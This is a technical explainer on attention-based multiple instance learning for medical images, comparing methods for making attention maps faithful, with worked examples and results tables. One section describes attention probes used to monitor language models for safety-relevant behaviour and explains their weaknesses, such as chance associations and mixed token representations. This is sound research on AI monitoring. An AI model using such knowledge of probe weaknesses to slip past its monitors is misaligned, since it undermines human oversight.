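In an example from Hense and colleagues, a TransMIL model missed an HPV infection. The LRP map showed evidence for infection along the border of the tumour, where a pathologist found many immune cells, a known sign of HPV, and stronger evidence against infection throughout the rest of the tumour. A doctor could see that the model had detected the sign but that the evidence against infection outweighed it. The attention map could not separate the two kinds of evidence. Single did no better. It gave every patch a score between 0.95 and 0.97, although the model's probability of infection for the whole slide was close to 0.

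Comparing such maps across several slides can expose a shortcut. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues took the 10% of patches with the highest LRP scores on each HPV-positive slide, counted the cells of each type in them, and grouped the slides by these counts. In one group, many of the highlighted cells were immune cells inside the tumour, as a pathologist would expect. In another, many were immune cells outside the tumour, and every slide in that group came from the tonsil. HPV-related tumours often grow there, so the model may have learned to recognise the tonsil instead of the infection.

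The faithful map suggests testing the model on uninfected tumours of the tonsil, which requires few patients. If the model also predicts HPV for these tumours, it is relying on the tumour's location. A low localisation score would have shown only that something was wrong. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with a model built on visual concepts that people can understand, so that an expert can intervene in it. Chraki and colleagues use counterfactuals earlier, to regularise attention during training.

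The maps also highlighted tumour cells on five HPV-positive slides where a pathologist found no typical sign of infection. The researchers suggest the model may have found a pattern unknown to pathologists. With only 43 positive slides in the dataset, a coincidence is also plausible. No map of this model can rule that out, but testing it on slides from another hospital could.

### Attention probes on language models

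Developers use the same kind of pooling to monitor large language models. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, for instance to detect a safety-relevant behaviour. The text is the bag, and its tokens are the instances. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives the output of one attention head as:

Σ_j exp(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j)

Here y_j is the processed activation at token j, and q and v are learned vectors. This is the main term of ABMIL's bag score, with v in place of c. Each token's signed contribution is therefore available without extra computation, but a heatmap of the weights alone would discard the sign.

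Tokens differ from blood cells because each token's activation already contains information from the tokens before it (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, 2026). Jain and Wallace's objection about mixed representations therefore applies to probes. For example, a large contribution from a full stop may reflect a threat made three sentences earlier. Removing activations at the pooling step tests which positions the probe used. To find out which words mattered, a developer has to delete words from the text and run the language model again.

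Attention can concentrate on one token even when training data is plentiful. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that softmax pooling often did this, although the probes had about 250,000 training stories. A rare behaviour may have only a few dozen labelled examples, and a probe trained on so few may also learn chance associations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training attention probes from three seeds and averaging their scores. Averaging scores, like averaging attention maps, cannot remove a chance association that all three probes share.

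## Training methods that make attention more reliable

Removing a chance association requires training information that contradicts it. A specialist's label on a folded cell would provide this, as would better use of the healthy samples, in which every cell is known to be harmless. Other methods add an assumption about where positive instances lie, or only limit how unevenly the weights can be distributed. Most of these methods were tested on how well the new model classifies bags, which is weak evidence about its attention map.

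### Modelling healthy cells

Kazeminia and colleagues proposed anomaly-aware pooling in 2022 as their answer to noisy attention. The method fits a Gaussian distribution to the embeddings of all cells from healthy training samples. This means computing their mean μ and their covariance matrix S, which records how much each number in the embedding varies and which numbers vary together. The anomaly score of any cell is its Mahalanobis distance from the healthy mean:

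d_k = √((h_k − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h_k − μ))

The distance measures how far a cell is from the average in standard deviations. Suppose healthy cells vary a lot in size (a standard deviation of 2) and little in elongation (0.5), and the two are uncorrelated. A cell 3 units larger than average has a distance of 3/2 = 1.5. A cell 2 units more elongated than average is more anomalous, with a distance of 2/0.5 = 4.

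Pooling then combines the anomaly score with the attention weight:

z = Σ_k (W_D d_k + W_A a_k) h_k

The network learns W_D and W_A, which set how much each score contributes. The method refits the Gaussian every five epochs because the encoder keeps changing.

The distance requires no positive bags because μ and S come from healthy cells alone. In the earlier example, a rarer diseased shape got little attention because only one of the five diseased patients had it. Its anomaly score would still be high, as long as the encoder represents what is unusual about it. Kazeminia and colleagues tested this by leaving sickle cell disease or thalassaemia out of training. A small share of the cells in samples from patients with the excluded disease still got high anomaly scores, but without cell labels they could not check whether those were the diseased cells.

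The method can also mark harmless oddities, because the distance measures how unusual a cell is, not whether it is related to disease. In the earlier example, folded cells made up 1% of all cells in the healthy samples. Suppose they lie five standard deviations from ordinary cells in one direction. One healthy person with folded cells is enough to prove them harmless, but including these cells in the fit widens a single Gaussian only slightly, and their distance is still 4.4. A mixture of several Gaussians could give folded cells their own component. Kazeminia and colleagues describe their model as a mixture but used only one component.

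The number of healthy people matters too. Threefold cross-validation leaves about 22 of the 33 healthy people for training. They supply thousands of cells, but a harmless trait that none of them has will look anomalous in a new patient. A laboratory can check for this problem by scoring cells from healthy people held out of training.

### Giving every cell a label

Kazeminia and colleagues combined the anomaly score with an auxiliary loss from Sadafi and colleagues. A second classifier looks at each cell separately, and training treats the bag's label as the label of every cell in it. The total loss in epoch E is:

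L = (1 − β^E) × bag loss + β^E × cell loss

Sadafi and colleagues set β to 0.5, so the cell loss makes up only 3% of the total loss after five epochs. Kazeminia and colleagues used 0.95, so it still makes up about 10% after 45 epochs.

Most of the cell labels in diseased samples are wrong, since often only 5–10% of the cells look abnormal. The cell loss helps anyway because all cells train the encoder equally, even those that receive little attention. The benefit should be largest when pooling discards most cells. This fits Sadafi and colleagues' results with max pooling, where adding the cell loss raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.70.

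The 2022 study tested each part separately, with five runs of each version:

| Pooling and loss | Accuracy | Standard deviation | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.752 | 0.009 | 0.741 |
| Attention, cell loss | 0.770 | 0.008 | 0.757 |
| Anomaly score | 0.630 | 0.029 | 0.604 |
| Anomaly score and attention | 0.760 | 0.019 | 0.743 |
| Anomaly score and attention, cell loss | 0.787 | 0.015 | 0.770 |

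The full method gains 3.5 percentage points over plain attention. Without the cell loss, adding the anomaly score gains only 0.8 points, less than the variation between runs. The anomaly score alone does much worse than attention. These figures all measure diagnosis. The only evidence that the cell scores improved is the example images and histograms described earlier, so the method's main purpose remains untested.

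With the cell loss, the cell classifier learns the same coincidences as attention does. Of the 50 folded cells in the ten training samples, 40 came from diseased people, so the classifier does best by giving a folded cell an 80% chance of being diseased.

Baručić and Kybic replace the crude labels with softer ones. In a negative bag, every instance gets the label 0, which is correct under the standard assumption. In a positive bag, each instance's label is its attention weight divided by the largest weight in the bag, so the most attended instance gets the label 1. The bag classifier also classifies individual instances. The influence of the instance loss doubles each epoch, from 0.001 up to 1, so that attention can improve before its weights count much as labels.

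On CAMELYON16, the instance AUC rose from 0.888 for ABMIL to 0.923, while the bag AUC stayed at about 0.88. These figures may measure the classifier's output and not the attention weights. The instance loss also has no direct effect on the attention logits, because the method blocks its gradient there. A laboratory that uses this method should therefore test both the attention map and a map of the instance predictions.

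Soft labels can pass on attention's mistakes. For the new patient with both kinds of diseased cell, the sickle cells would get a label of 1, the folded healthy cells 0.20 and the rarer diseased cells only 0.04. Folded cells in healthy samples would get labels of 0, which would counteract the 0.20 label.

### Assuming that neighbours belong together

In a scan, bleeding that is visible on one slice is usually visible on the next. Smooth attention builds this in by adding a penalty on differences between neighbouring attention logits:

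penalty = λ × ½ Σ_j Σ_k A_jk (e_j − e_k)²

A_jk is positive if instances j and k are neighbours and zero otherwise. With A_jk = 1 for neighbours and λ = 1, seven slices with logits of 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0 have a penalty of 54. If the three high logits are next to each other, as in 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, the penalty falls to 18. Equal logits have no penalty, so a λ that is too large pushes the model towards plain averaging.

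*Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* extends this with a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each logit, draws several sets of logits from these distributions, and averages the resulting predictions. The penalty also gives less weight to neighbours whose embeddings differ, so that it does not blur the edge of a tumour. On 1,150 head CT scans, smoothing raised ABMIL's bag AUC from 0.879 to 0.902, whether or not the model predicted variances. On the CAMELYON16 slides, the probabilistic version raised the AUC from 0.975 to 0.979.

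In some of the paper's examples, the variance map shows high variance for healthy patches that wrongly received high attention, which would warn a doctor not to rely on those patches. But the paper shows maps for only three positive bags from each of its three datasets, and it acknowledges that the method does not solve the localisation problem.

Harvey and colleagues did measure localisation for their own method, Normal Guidance, which pulls the attention weights on a scan towards a bell curve. The network's current weights determine where the curve lies and how wide it is:

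mean position m = Σ_k k a_k

variance v = Σ_k k² a_k − m²

The method evaluates a normal curve with this mean and variance at every slice and rescales the values to sum to 1. These are the target weights r_k. The loss for one scan is:

L = cross-entropy + λ Σ_k r_k log(r_k / a_k)

Training holds the target fixed during each step and then recomputes it. The gradient of the added term with respect to slice k's attention logit is λ(a_k − r_k), so the term pushes up the logit of every slice whose weight is below its target.

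Unlike the ordinary gradient, this gradient does not shrink when the diagnosis is right or the slice has little attention. With λ = 1, a slice with an attention weight of 0.01 and a target of 0.20 gets a gradient of magnitude 0.19.

Pulling the attention weights toward a single normal curve can also be wrong. Suppose five slices have weights of 0.05, 0.40, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.10, and slices 2 and 4 show separate injuries. The mean position is 3.1 and the variance is 1.39, so the target weights are 0.07, 0.23, 0.35, 0.26 and 0.10. Training raises the logit of slice 3, which shows no injury, by 0.30 and lowers the logits of slices 2 and 4. For such cases, Harvey and colleagues give each of TransMIL's eight attention heads its own curve.

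The table compares instance AUCs with and without guidance. It also includes a smoothing operator, which blends the embeddings of neighbouring slices.

| Model | Head CT | Chest CT | Abdomen CT | Artificial bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 0.736 | 0.558 | 0.526 | 0.546 |
| ABMIL, smoothing operator | 0.831 | 0.688 | 0.564 | 0.693 |
| ABMIL, Normal Guidance | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.663 | 0.541 |
| TransMIL | 0.792 | 0.585 | 0.579 | 0.593 |
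| TransMIL, Normal Guidance per head | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.634 | 0.706 |
| Ceiling, trained with slice labels | 0.896 | 0.871 | 0.717 | 0.884 |

On chest CT, guidance lifted ABMIL from near chance to within 0.005 of the ceiling without using a single slice label.

Guidance did not help ABMIL on the artificial bags, probably because ABMIL computes each logit from one instance alone, and the random numbers in an artificial instance contain no information about its position. ABMIL therefore cannot produce a bell curve on these bags with any loss. On CT, it can infer a slice's position from its appearance. The smoothing operator and TransMIL both combine information across instances, and both did better on the artificial bags.

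The same reasoning suggests that in the chest experiment, ABMIL may have learned to recognise the level where clots usually appear instead of the clots themselves. Its bag AUC rose only from 0.664 to 0.678, and the researchers measured localisation only on positive scans. Attention that always highlighted the usual level would score well on those scans and look just as convincing in a patient without a clot. Harvey and colleagues warn that better agreement with experts does not show that the highlighted slices caused the prediction. A removal test would help check whether they did.

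Adding position information to a model does not guarantee that the model uses it. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* shuffled the coordinates of tissue patches and found that the AUC of several models barely changed, even on a task where tissue structure matters. In a synthetic task that depended only on whether five key digits were close together, TransMIL had an AUC of 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Shuffling a test scan is not a useful check for ABMIL with smoothing or guidance, because the trained model ignores order by design. A developer can instead train a second model on shuffled slices and check whether its attention maps are worse.

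These methods suit scans and may suit tissue if the assumption is extended to two dimensions, but not blood samples, where cells land next to each other on the slide by chance. Because the assumption is not learned from data, it should help most when data is scarce. However, even the smallest of Harvey and colleagues' collections had more than 3,000 training scans.

### Spreading the weights

Several methods target attention that piles up on a few instances. The simplest adds a reward for entropy, the measure of evenness introduced earlier. Zhang, Shui and colleagues (2024), in *AEM*, use this loss:

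L = cross-entropy + λ Σ_k a_k log a_k

The gradient of the added sum with respect to an instance's logit is a_k (log a_k + H), where a_k is the instance's attention weight and H is the entropy of the bag's weights. Minimising this sum therefore lowers the logit of every instance whose weight exceeds e^(−H) and raises the rest. The gradient does not depend on the bag's label or the class score, so it is the same for a tumour patch and a healthy patch with equal weights in the same bag.

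This is why spreading attention cures concentration without making attention correct. In the new patient with both kinds of diseased cell, halving every logit makes the weights more even:

| Measure | Original logits | Halved logits |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each sickle cell | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| Weight of each rarer diseased cell | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Weight of each folded healthy cell | 0.019 | 0.013 |
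| Share of attention on diseased cells | 49% | 17% |
| Instance AUC | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Halving the logits does not change the order of the cells, so the folded cells still rank above the rarer diseased ones. Most of the attention taken from the sickle cells went to ordinary healthy cells. Real training with an entropy term also changes the parameters, rather than only halving the logits, so the ranking may improve or get worse.

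With the same encoder, the entropy term raised ABMIL's classification F1 score from 0.914 to 0.951 on CAMELYON16 and from 0.522 to 0.638 on CAMELYON17, a related lymph-node dataset. The standard deviation between runs fell from 0.031 to 0.004 on CAMELYON16 and from 0.050 to 0.007 on CAMELYON17. But Zhang, Shui and colleagues chose λ by validation performance on bags, which is a poor guide to attention, as earlier sections showed. They also warn that too large a λ turns attention into mean pooling, which had an AUC of only 0.569 on CAMELYON16, where tumours can be tiny.

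Masking encourages the network to use more of the evidence in a bag. In Zhang and colleagues' ACMIL, training randomly hides some of the instances with the most attention and redistributes their weight among the others. If a hidden patch had a weight of 0.60, all remaining weights rise by a factor of 2.5. The predicted probability usually falls as well, so the bag's error grows. The higher weights and larger error both strengthen the training signal for tumour patches that had received little attention. ACMIL also uses several attention branches, so that each can pick out a different pattern.

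Chraki and colleagues later measured how well ACMIL's attention located tumour patches on CAMELYON16. It scored 95.4% on their precision–recall measure, compared with 93.2% for ABMIL. The gain is modest, but ABMIL had little room for improvement. Masking is riskier when positive instances are very rare. If a sample has one diseased cell and training hides it, the network is trained to classify a bag of healthy cells as diseased, which it can do only by learning some feature that matches the label by chance.

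Instance dropout is a more general method that removes instances during training. Ye and colleagues describe a version that removes the most-attended patches together with patches similar to them. This suits slides, because hiding one tumour patch achieves little if a hundred nearly identical patches remain.

Pseudo-bags also limit how much attention can concentrate on a few patches. Models such as DTFD-MIL split each slide's patches into several smaller bags, pool each one and then combine the results, so a patch competes for attention only with others in its own pseudo-bag. However, as shown earlier, many pseudo-bags from a slide with little tumour inherit a wrong label, and splitting adds no patients. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, DTFD-MIL had a higher F1 score than ABMIL on CAMELYON16 (0.948 against 0.914) but a lower one on BRACS (0.612 against 0.680).

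### Steadying attention during training

Ye and colleagues' own method, ASMIL, addresses attention that keeps shifting between epochs. It keeps a second copy of the attention network, the anchor, which follows the first slowly:

anchor parameters ← m × anchor parameters + (1 − m) × current parameters

If m is 0.99, each step moves the anchor 1% of the way towards the current network, so short-lived swings largely cancel out. Training penalises the difference between the network's weights and the anchor's, and developers discard the anchor afterwards.

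The anchor also replaces the softmax with a normalised sigmoid, which divides each sigmoid(e_k) by the sum of the sigmoids over the bag. For logits of 8, 4 and −4, the softmax gives weights of 0.982, 0.018 and 0.000006, while the normalised sigmoid gives 0.500, 0.491 and 0.009. The normalised sigmoid makes the two larger weights nearly equal and keeps the third small, which an entropy term does not reliably do. It made the gradients vanish when used in the main network, so Ye and colleagues used it only in the anchor.

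They also added both parts to a standard ABMIL model. On BRACS, the anchor raised the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.751, and adding the normalised sigmoid raised it to 0.753. On CAMELYON16, the score rose from 0.914 to 0.951 with the anchor and to 0.953 with both. Nearly all the gain for ABMIL therefore came from the anchor's slow updates rather than the sigmoid's flatter weights.

These are again bag-level scores. Ye and colleagues report better tumour localisation for the complete ASMIL system, but that system also has a different architecture, so the result does not isolate the anchor's effect. The anchor changes each logit in proportion to the difference between the two networks' attention weights, without using a class score. It is an average over one training run, so it reflects the same patients and chance patterns as that run, much as an ensemble over seeds does. It is also likely to be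 hard to combine with instance dropout, because the two networks must see the same instances for their weights to be comparable.

### Training against a second attention map

CAR-MIL, the 2026 method of Chraki and colleagues, trains two attention networks side by side. They share the encoder and the bag classifier but have their own weights. The first, called factual, produces the diagnosis. The second, called counterfactual, has to produce a different diagnosis while keeping its attention logits close to the factual ones. The loss has three parts:

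L = cross-entropy + α × contrast loss + λ × distance between the two sets of logits

For a positive bag in a two-class problem, let s be the bag score under the factual weights and s′ the score under the counterfactual weights. The contrast loss is log(1 + e^(−(s − s′))), which is small only if s is much larger than s′.

The contrast loss keeps training attention after the diagnosis is right. It pushes a factual logit in the same direction as cross-entropy does, but scales the push by 1 − sigmoid(s − s′) instead of the bag's error. When the predicted probability is 0.99, the bag's error is only 0.01, but if s exceeds s′ by 1, the new factor is 0.27. At α = 1, the contrast loss then pushes attention towards high-scoring instances 27 times as strongly as cross-entropy does.

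Chraki and colleagues tested the maps on bags of handwritten digits where the evidence for each label was known. In one task, a bag was positive if it contained two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. In the other, the class depended on whether the bag contained an 8, a 9, both or neither. The table gives precision–recall scores (in percent) for ranking the supporting digits, and the average of the scores for supporting and opposing digits.

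| Map | Consecutive digits, supporting | Consecutive digits, average | 8s and 9s, supporting | 8s and 9s, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL, attention | 76.9 | 61.5 | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| ABMIL, Single | 78.5 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| CAR-MIL, attention | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

For supporting digits, CAR-MIL clearly beat ABMIL on the first task and tied with it on the second. Its large gains in the average come mainly from a second map that shows opposing evidence, for which ABMIL can only reverse its attention weights. On the second task, a developer could have got most of that gain by keeping the ordinary ABMIL model and explaining it with Single.

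On CAMELYON16, the localisation score depended on how the method measured the distance between the two sets of logits. Absolute differences raised the score from ABMIL's 93.2% to 94.8%, but cosine distance lowered it to 91.7%. The cosine version gave better diagnoses on the two hardest tissue tasks, so selecting the distance by bag scores could again produce a worse attention map. For TransMIL, the method raised localisation only from 28.2% to 32.6%.

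Chraki and colleagues also ran a patch-removal test, in which CAR-MIL's confidence fell smoothly and ABMIL's did not. They ranked CAR-MIL's patches by the difference between its two maps but ABMIL's by plain attention, so part of CAR-MIL's advantage may come from the ranking rather than the training.

CAR-MIL suits tasks where evidence against a class matters, or where instances matter only in combination. It adds no new information about the cells, so if folded cells have a high class score by coincidence, the contrast loss moves attention towards them too.

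### Labelling a few instances

Labels on individual cells can directly show that a feature matches the bag labels only by coincidence. The simplest way to use them is to give attention a target in the bags that have cell labels, as Normal Guidance does, but to spread that target over the cells a specialist marked as diseased. Harvey and colleagues mention this option but note that it departs from learning with bag labels alone.

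Suppose the sample from the new patient with ten diseased cells is in the training set, and a specialist has marked all ten. Each marked cell then has a target weight of 0.1. One step of size 1 on the target term raises the logit of a rarer diseased cell by 0.096. The bag label alone would lower that logit by 0.004, because the cell's class score is below the bag's average. The specialist's marks therefore reverse the direction of learning for the diseased cells that were getting too little attention weight.

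Baručić and Kybic compared ABMIL with a classifier trained on every instance label, which indicates how much labels could add. The fully supervised classifier ranked instances better on both CAMELYON16 and a set of group photographs, where the task was to recognise young people. On the photographs, its instance AUC was 0.826, against 0.765 for ABMIL. Full labels did not improve bag classification on either dataset, so a laboratory that measures only the accuracy of its diagnoses would see no reason to collect them.

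Labeling a few cells will achieve less than full supervision, and the choice of cells matters. Twenty cells from each of ten patients can rule out more coincidences than 200 cells from one patient, whose cells may be unusual. Good candidates for the specialist to label are cells whose attention weights change when the model is retrained and high-attention cells that look healthy.

### Starting from better embeddings

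An encoder pretrained on many unlabelled images of the same kind adds information from outside the training set. If it represents all sickle cells similarly, a few patients are enough to reveal what they have in common. Ye and colleagues' results with a few hundred training slides indicate roughly how large the effect is. The table shows their bag AUCs for an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs and one pretrained on tissue images.

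| Method | CAMELYON16, photographs | CAMELYON16, tissue | BRACS, photographs | BRACS, tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 0.790 | 0.945 | 0.723 | 0.866 |
| ABMIL with entropy term | 0.859 | 0.974 | 0.764 | 0.905 |
| ASMIL | 0.870 | 0.985 | 0.810 | 0.914 |

Plain ABMIL with the tissue encoder beat ASMIL with the photograph encoder on both datasets. The two encoders also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer with few slides should probably change the encoder before trying a new attention mechanism.

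A good encoder does not guarantee good attention. Chraki and colleagues used the same pathology encoder, UNI, for all their main comparisons, and TransMIL still located tumour patches poorly. But the encoder does limit how accurate an attention map can be. On the abdominal scans, even the upper bound on accuracy was low, so better attention training alone could not have produced a good map.

Larger embeddings also make it more likely that some feature separates the positive and negative bags by chance. With ten balanced training bags, compressing 512 independent yes/no traits to 20 before training would lower the expected number of traits that do so perfectly from 1 to 0.04. But compression keeps the most common kinds of variation, so it may discard a rare diseased shape.

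Kazeminia, Marr and Rieck train the encoder differently, for cases where no suitable pretrained one exists. They note that anomaly-aware pooling still needs a lot of training data to perform at its best. Their method joins the cells of a bag into larger and larger groups, nearest first, and records the distances at which groups merge. It does this for both the original images and their embeddings, and penalises the encoder when the two sets of distances differ. The penalty preserves how the cells cluster and requires no labels.

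On the small anaemia dataset, the method improved classification by 5.5% on average over earlier models. On a toy problem, accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.80, but with a standard deviation of 0.22 over five runs. The researchers measure the distance between images pixel by pixel, which also captures differences in brightness and cell rotation, so some of the preserved structure may be irrelevant to disease. The gains are in classifying bags, and better embeddings do not necessarily produce better attention weights.

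Developers can also pretrain the attention network on a larger, related dataset that uses the same encoder. Training then starts from attention weights that already favour certain instances, instead of nearly equal ones. This should help if the same kinds of cell matter for the diseases in both datasets. Otherwise, a small training set may not be enough to correct the pretrained preference. Comparing the instance AUC before and after training on the new patients would show whether the preference suited the new disease and, if not, whether training corrected it.

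### Matching the method to the fault

The tests in the earlier sections detect different faults, and most methods address only one or two of them. After applying a method, a developer should repeat the test that exposed the fault, using patients whose data was not used to choose the settings.

| Observed fault | Method to try first | Evidence that the map improves |
|---|---|---|
| Rare diseased cell types get low weights, and healthy samples are plentiful | Anomaly-aware pooling | Example images and histograms |
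| High weights fall on isolated slices of a scan | Normal Guidance | Instance AUC on three CT collections |
| A few patches hold most of the weight, but the tumour is larger | Masking the most-attended patches | Small gain in localisation on CAMELYON16 |
| The map keeps changing between epochs | Anchor model | Bag scores only, when added to ABMIL |
| The map changes with the random seed | Averaging the weights of about 20 models | Instance AUC on synthetic bags and tumour cells |
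| The removal test fails | Signed contributions or Single, without retraining | Removal tests on tissue slides |
| The removal test passes, but the highlighted cells are healthy | More patients, or labels on a few cells | Instance AUC with full labels, possibly of the classifier's output |
| Cells of a rare class get little attention | Separate attention weights for each class | Example heatmaps |
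| Even a classifier trained on instance labels locates disease poorly | An encoder pretrained on similar images | Bag AUC only |
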